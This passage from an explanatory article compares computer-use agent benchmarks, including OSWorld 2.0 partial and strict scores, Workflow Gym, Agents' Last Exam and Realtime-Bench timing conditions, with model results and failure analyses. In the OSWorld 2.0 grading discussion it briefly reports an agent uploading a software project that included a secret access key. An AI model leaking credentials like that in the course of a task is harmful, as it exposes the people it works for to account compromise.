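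The input files are authentic or adapted from authentic ones where possible. For websites, the researchers run their own copies of services such as email and banking. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work, so most of the tasks are realistic imitations of office work rather than records of it.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the credit earned for passing checkpoints, while the strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every one. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld, had the best results in the original tests, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. On the tasks it did not finish, it still earned an average of about 43% of the credit.

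The drop from 83.5% to 20.6% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the new tasks are longer, involve more programs and have more ways to fail. Length clearly matters, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, while no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But completion rates were low even on the shorter tasks, so a few very long ones cannot explain the overall result.

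The errors are also concentrated in particular tasks. If Claude Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. The researchers found that agents usually handled clicking and coding well, but lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived late, and guessed when they should have asked. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, so they have a lot of room to gain from the checking described above.

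Later systems have done much better. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists these results.

| System | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |

Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1, so the two rows are not directly comparable. Still, the strict scores differ by 13 points and the partial scores by only 5, which suggests that the systems differ more in how often they finish tasks than in how much progress they make.

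Readers also have to check which score a source uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the model 72.6%, which is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. The chart from Epoch AI, a research group, uses the strict score. Someone who compared the page with the chart without reading the notes would conclude that GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of everything else.

Grading whole tasks is harder than matching an answer to a key. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the grading program checks only the places along the way, it could give an agent credit for a driving route. Checking only the final state can also miss damage the agent caused. One agent uploaded a software project but included a secret access key in the files. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from the score.

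#### Professional software and live websites

ByteDance's Workflow Gym tests models on work such as mechanical design, mapping and video editing in 56 professional programs. According to 机器之心's *Workflow Gym* (2026), a Chinese news report, the developers began with more than 1,000 tasks from experts' daily work and kept 338 that had no ready-made solution online. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate of the models tested, at 30.67% of attempts, though it had scored over 70% on OSWorld.

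Given three attempts at each task, the best models solved only about 41% of tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a 31% success rate per attempt would have meant solving 67%. As with the scientific images, retrying helps less than this calculation suggests because a model keeps failing the same tasks. The report lists unfamiliarity with professional software among the main causes of failure, and a second attempt does not fix that. These results are from June 2026, and the newer systems that did much better on OSWorld 2.0 might well do better here too.

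Agents' Last Exam covers even more kinds of work, with over 1,000 expert tasks from 55 professional fields. On the benchmark's newest version, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The top three are within a point of each other and below 50%, so the benchmark looks more stagnant than saturated. It is only partly a visual test, because graphical programs are the main tool in 34% of its public tasks.

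All these benchmarks keep the agent in a controlled environment, while others, such as Online-Mind2Web, use live websites. Live sites are more authentic, but they block automated visitors and their design and content change, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tasks. OSWorld 2.0 uses purpose-built copies of websites for this reason. Developers need the copies to find out why an agent failed, but they also need to test it on live sites before release.

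### When the world does not wait

Most computer-use benchmarks set no limit on how long the agent can take before each action. In real use, an auction may end or the last ticket may sell while the agent is still deciding. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games, under three timing conditions.

The paused clock stops the environment while the model is thinking. The wall clock lets it run in real time, so a slow connection or an overloaded server also uses up the model's time. The token clock removes that effect by counting one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so an answer of 1,500 tokens takes about 23 seconds on any hardware. These are the success rates of two models set to reason at length.

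| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

In this matched comparison, two models tie when the environment pauses while they respond but differ by ten points when it keeps running. Their scores on the token clock also show that faster servers alone would not close the gap.

More reasoning helped all six models tested when the clock was paused, but it sometimes hurt under time pressure. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5's task success rate fell from 44% with little reasoning to 30% with a lot, while Kimi K3's rose from 24% to 36%. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline but kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds and ran out of time.

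GPT-6 Astra did best under wall-clock timing, completing 44% of tasks on average and 36% in all three attempts. At the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 32%. People acted about once every 0.9 seconds, while the agents took 3 to 11 seconds per action. On the websites, people succeeded only 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. Someone who regularly buys tickets would already know the rules, so the human score is probably a poor guide to how experienced users would do.
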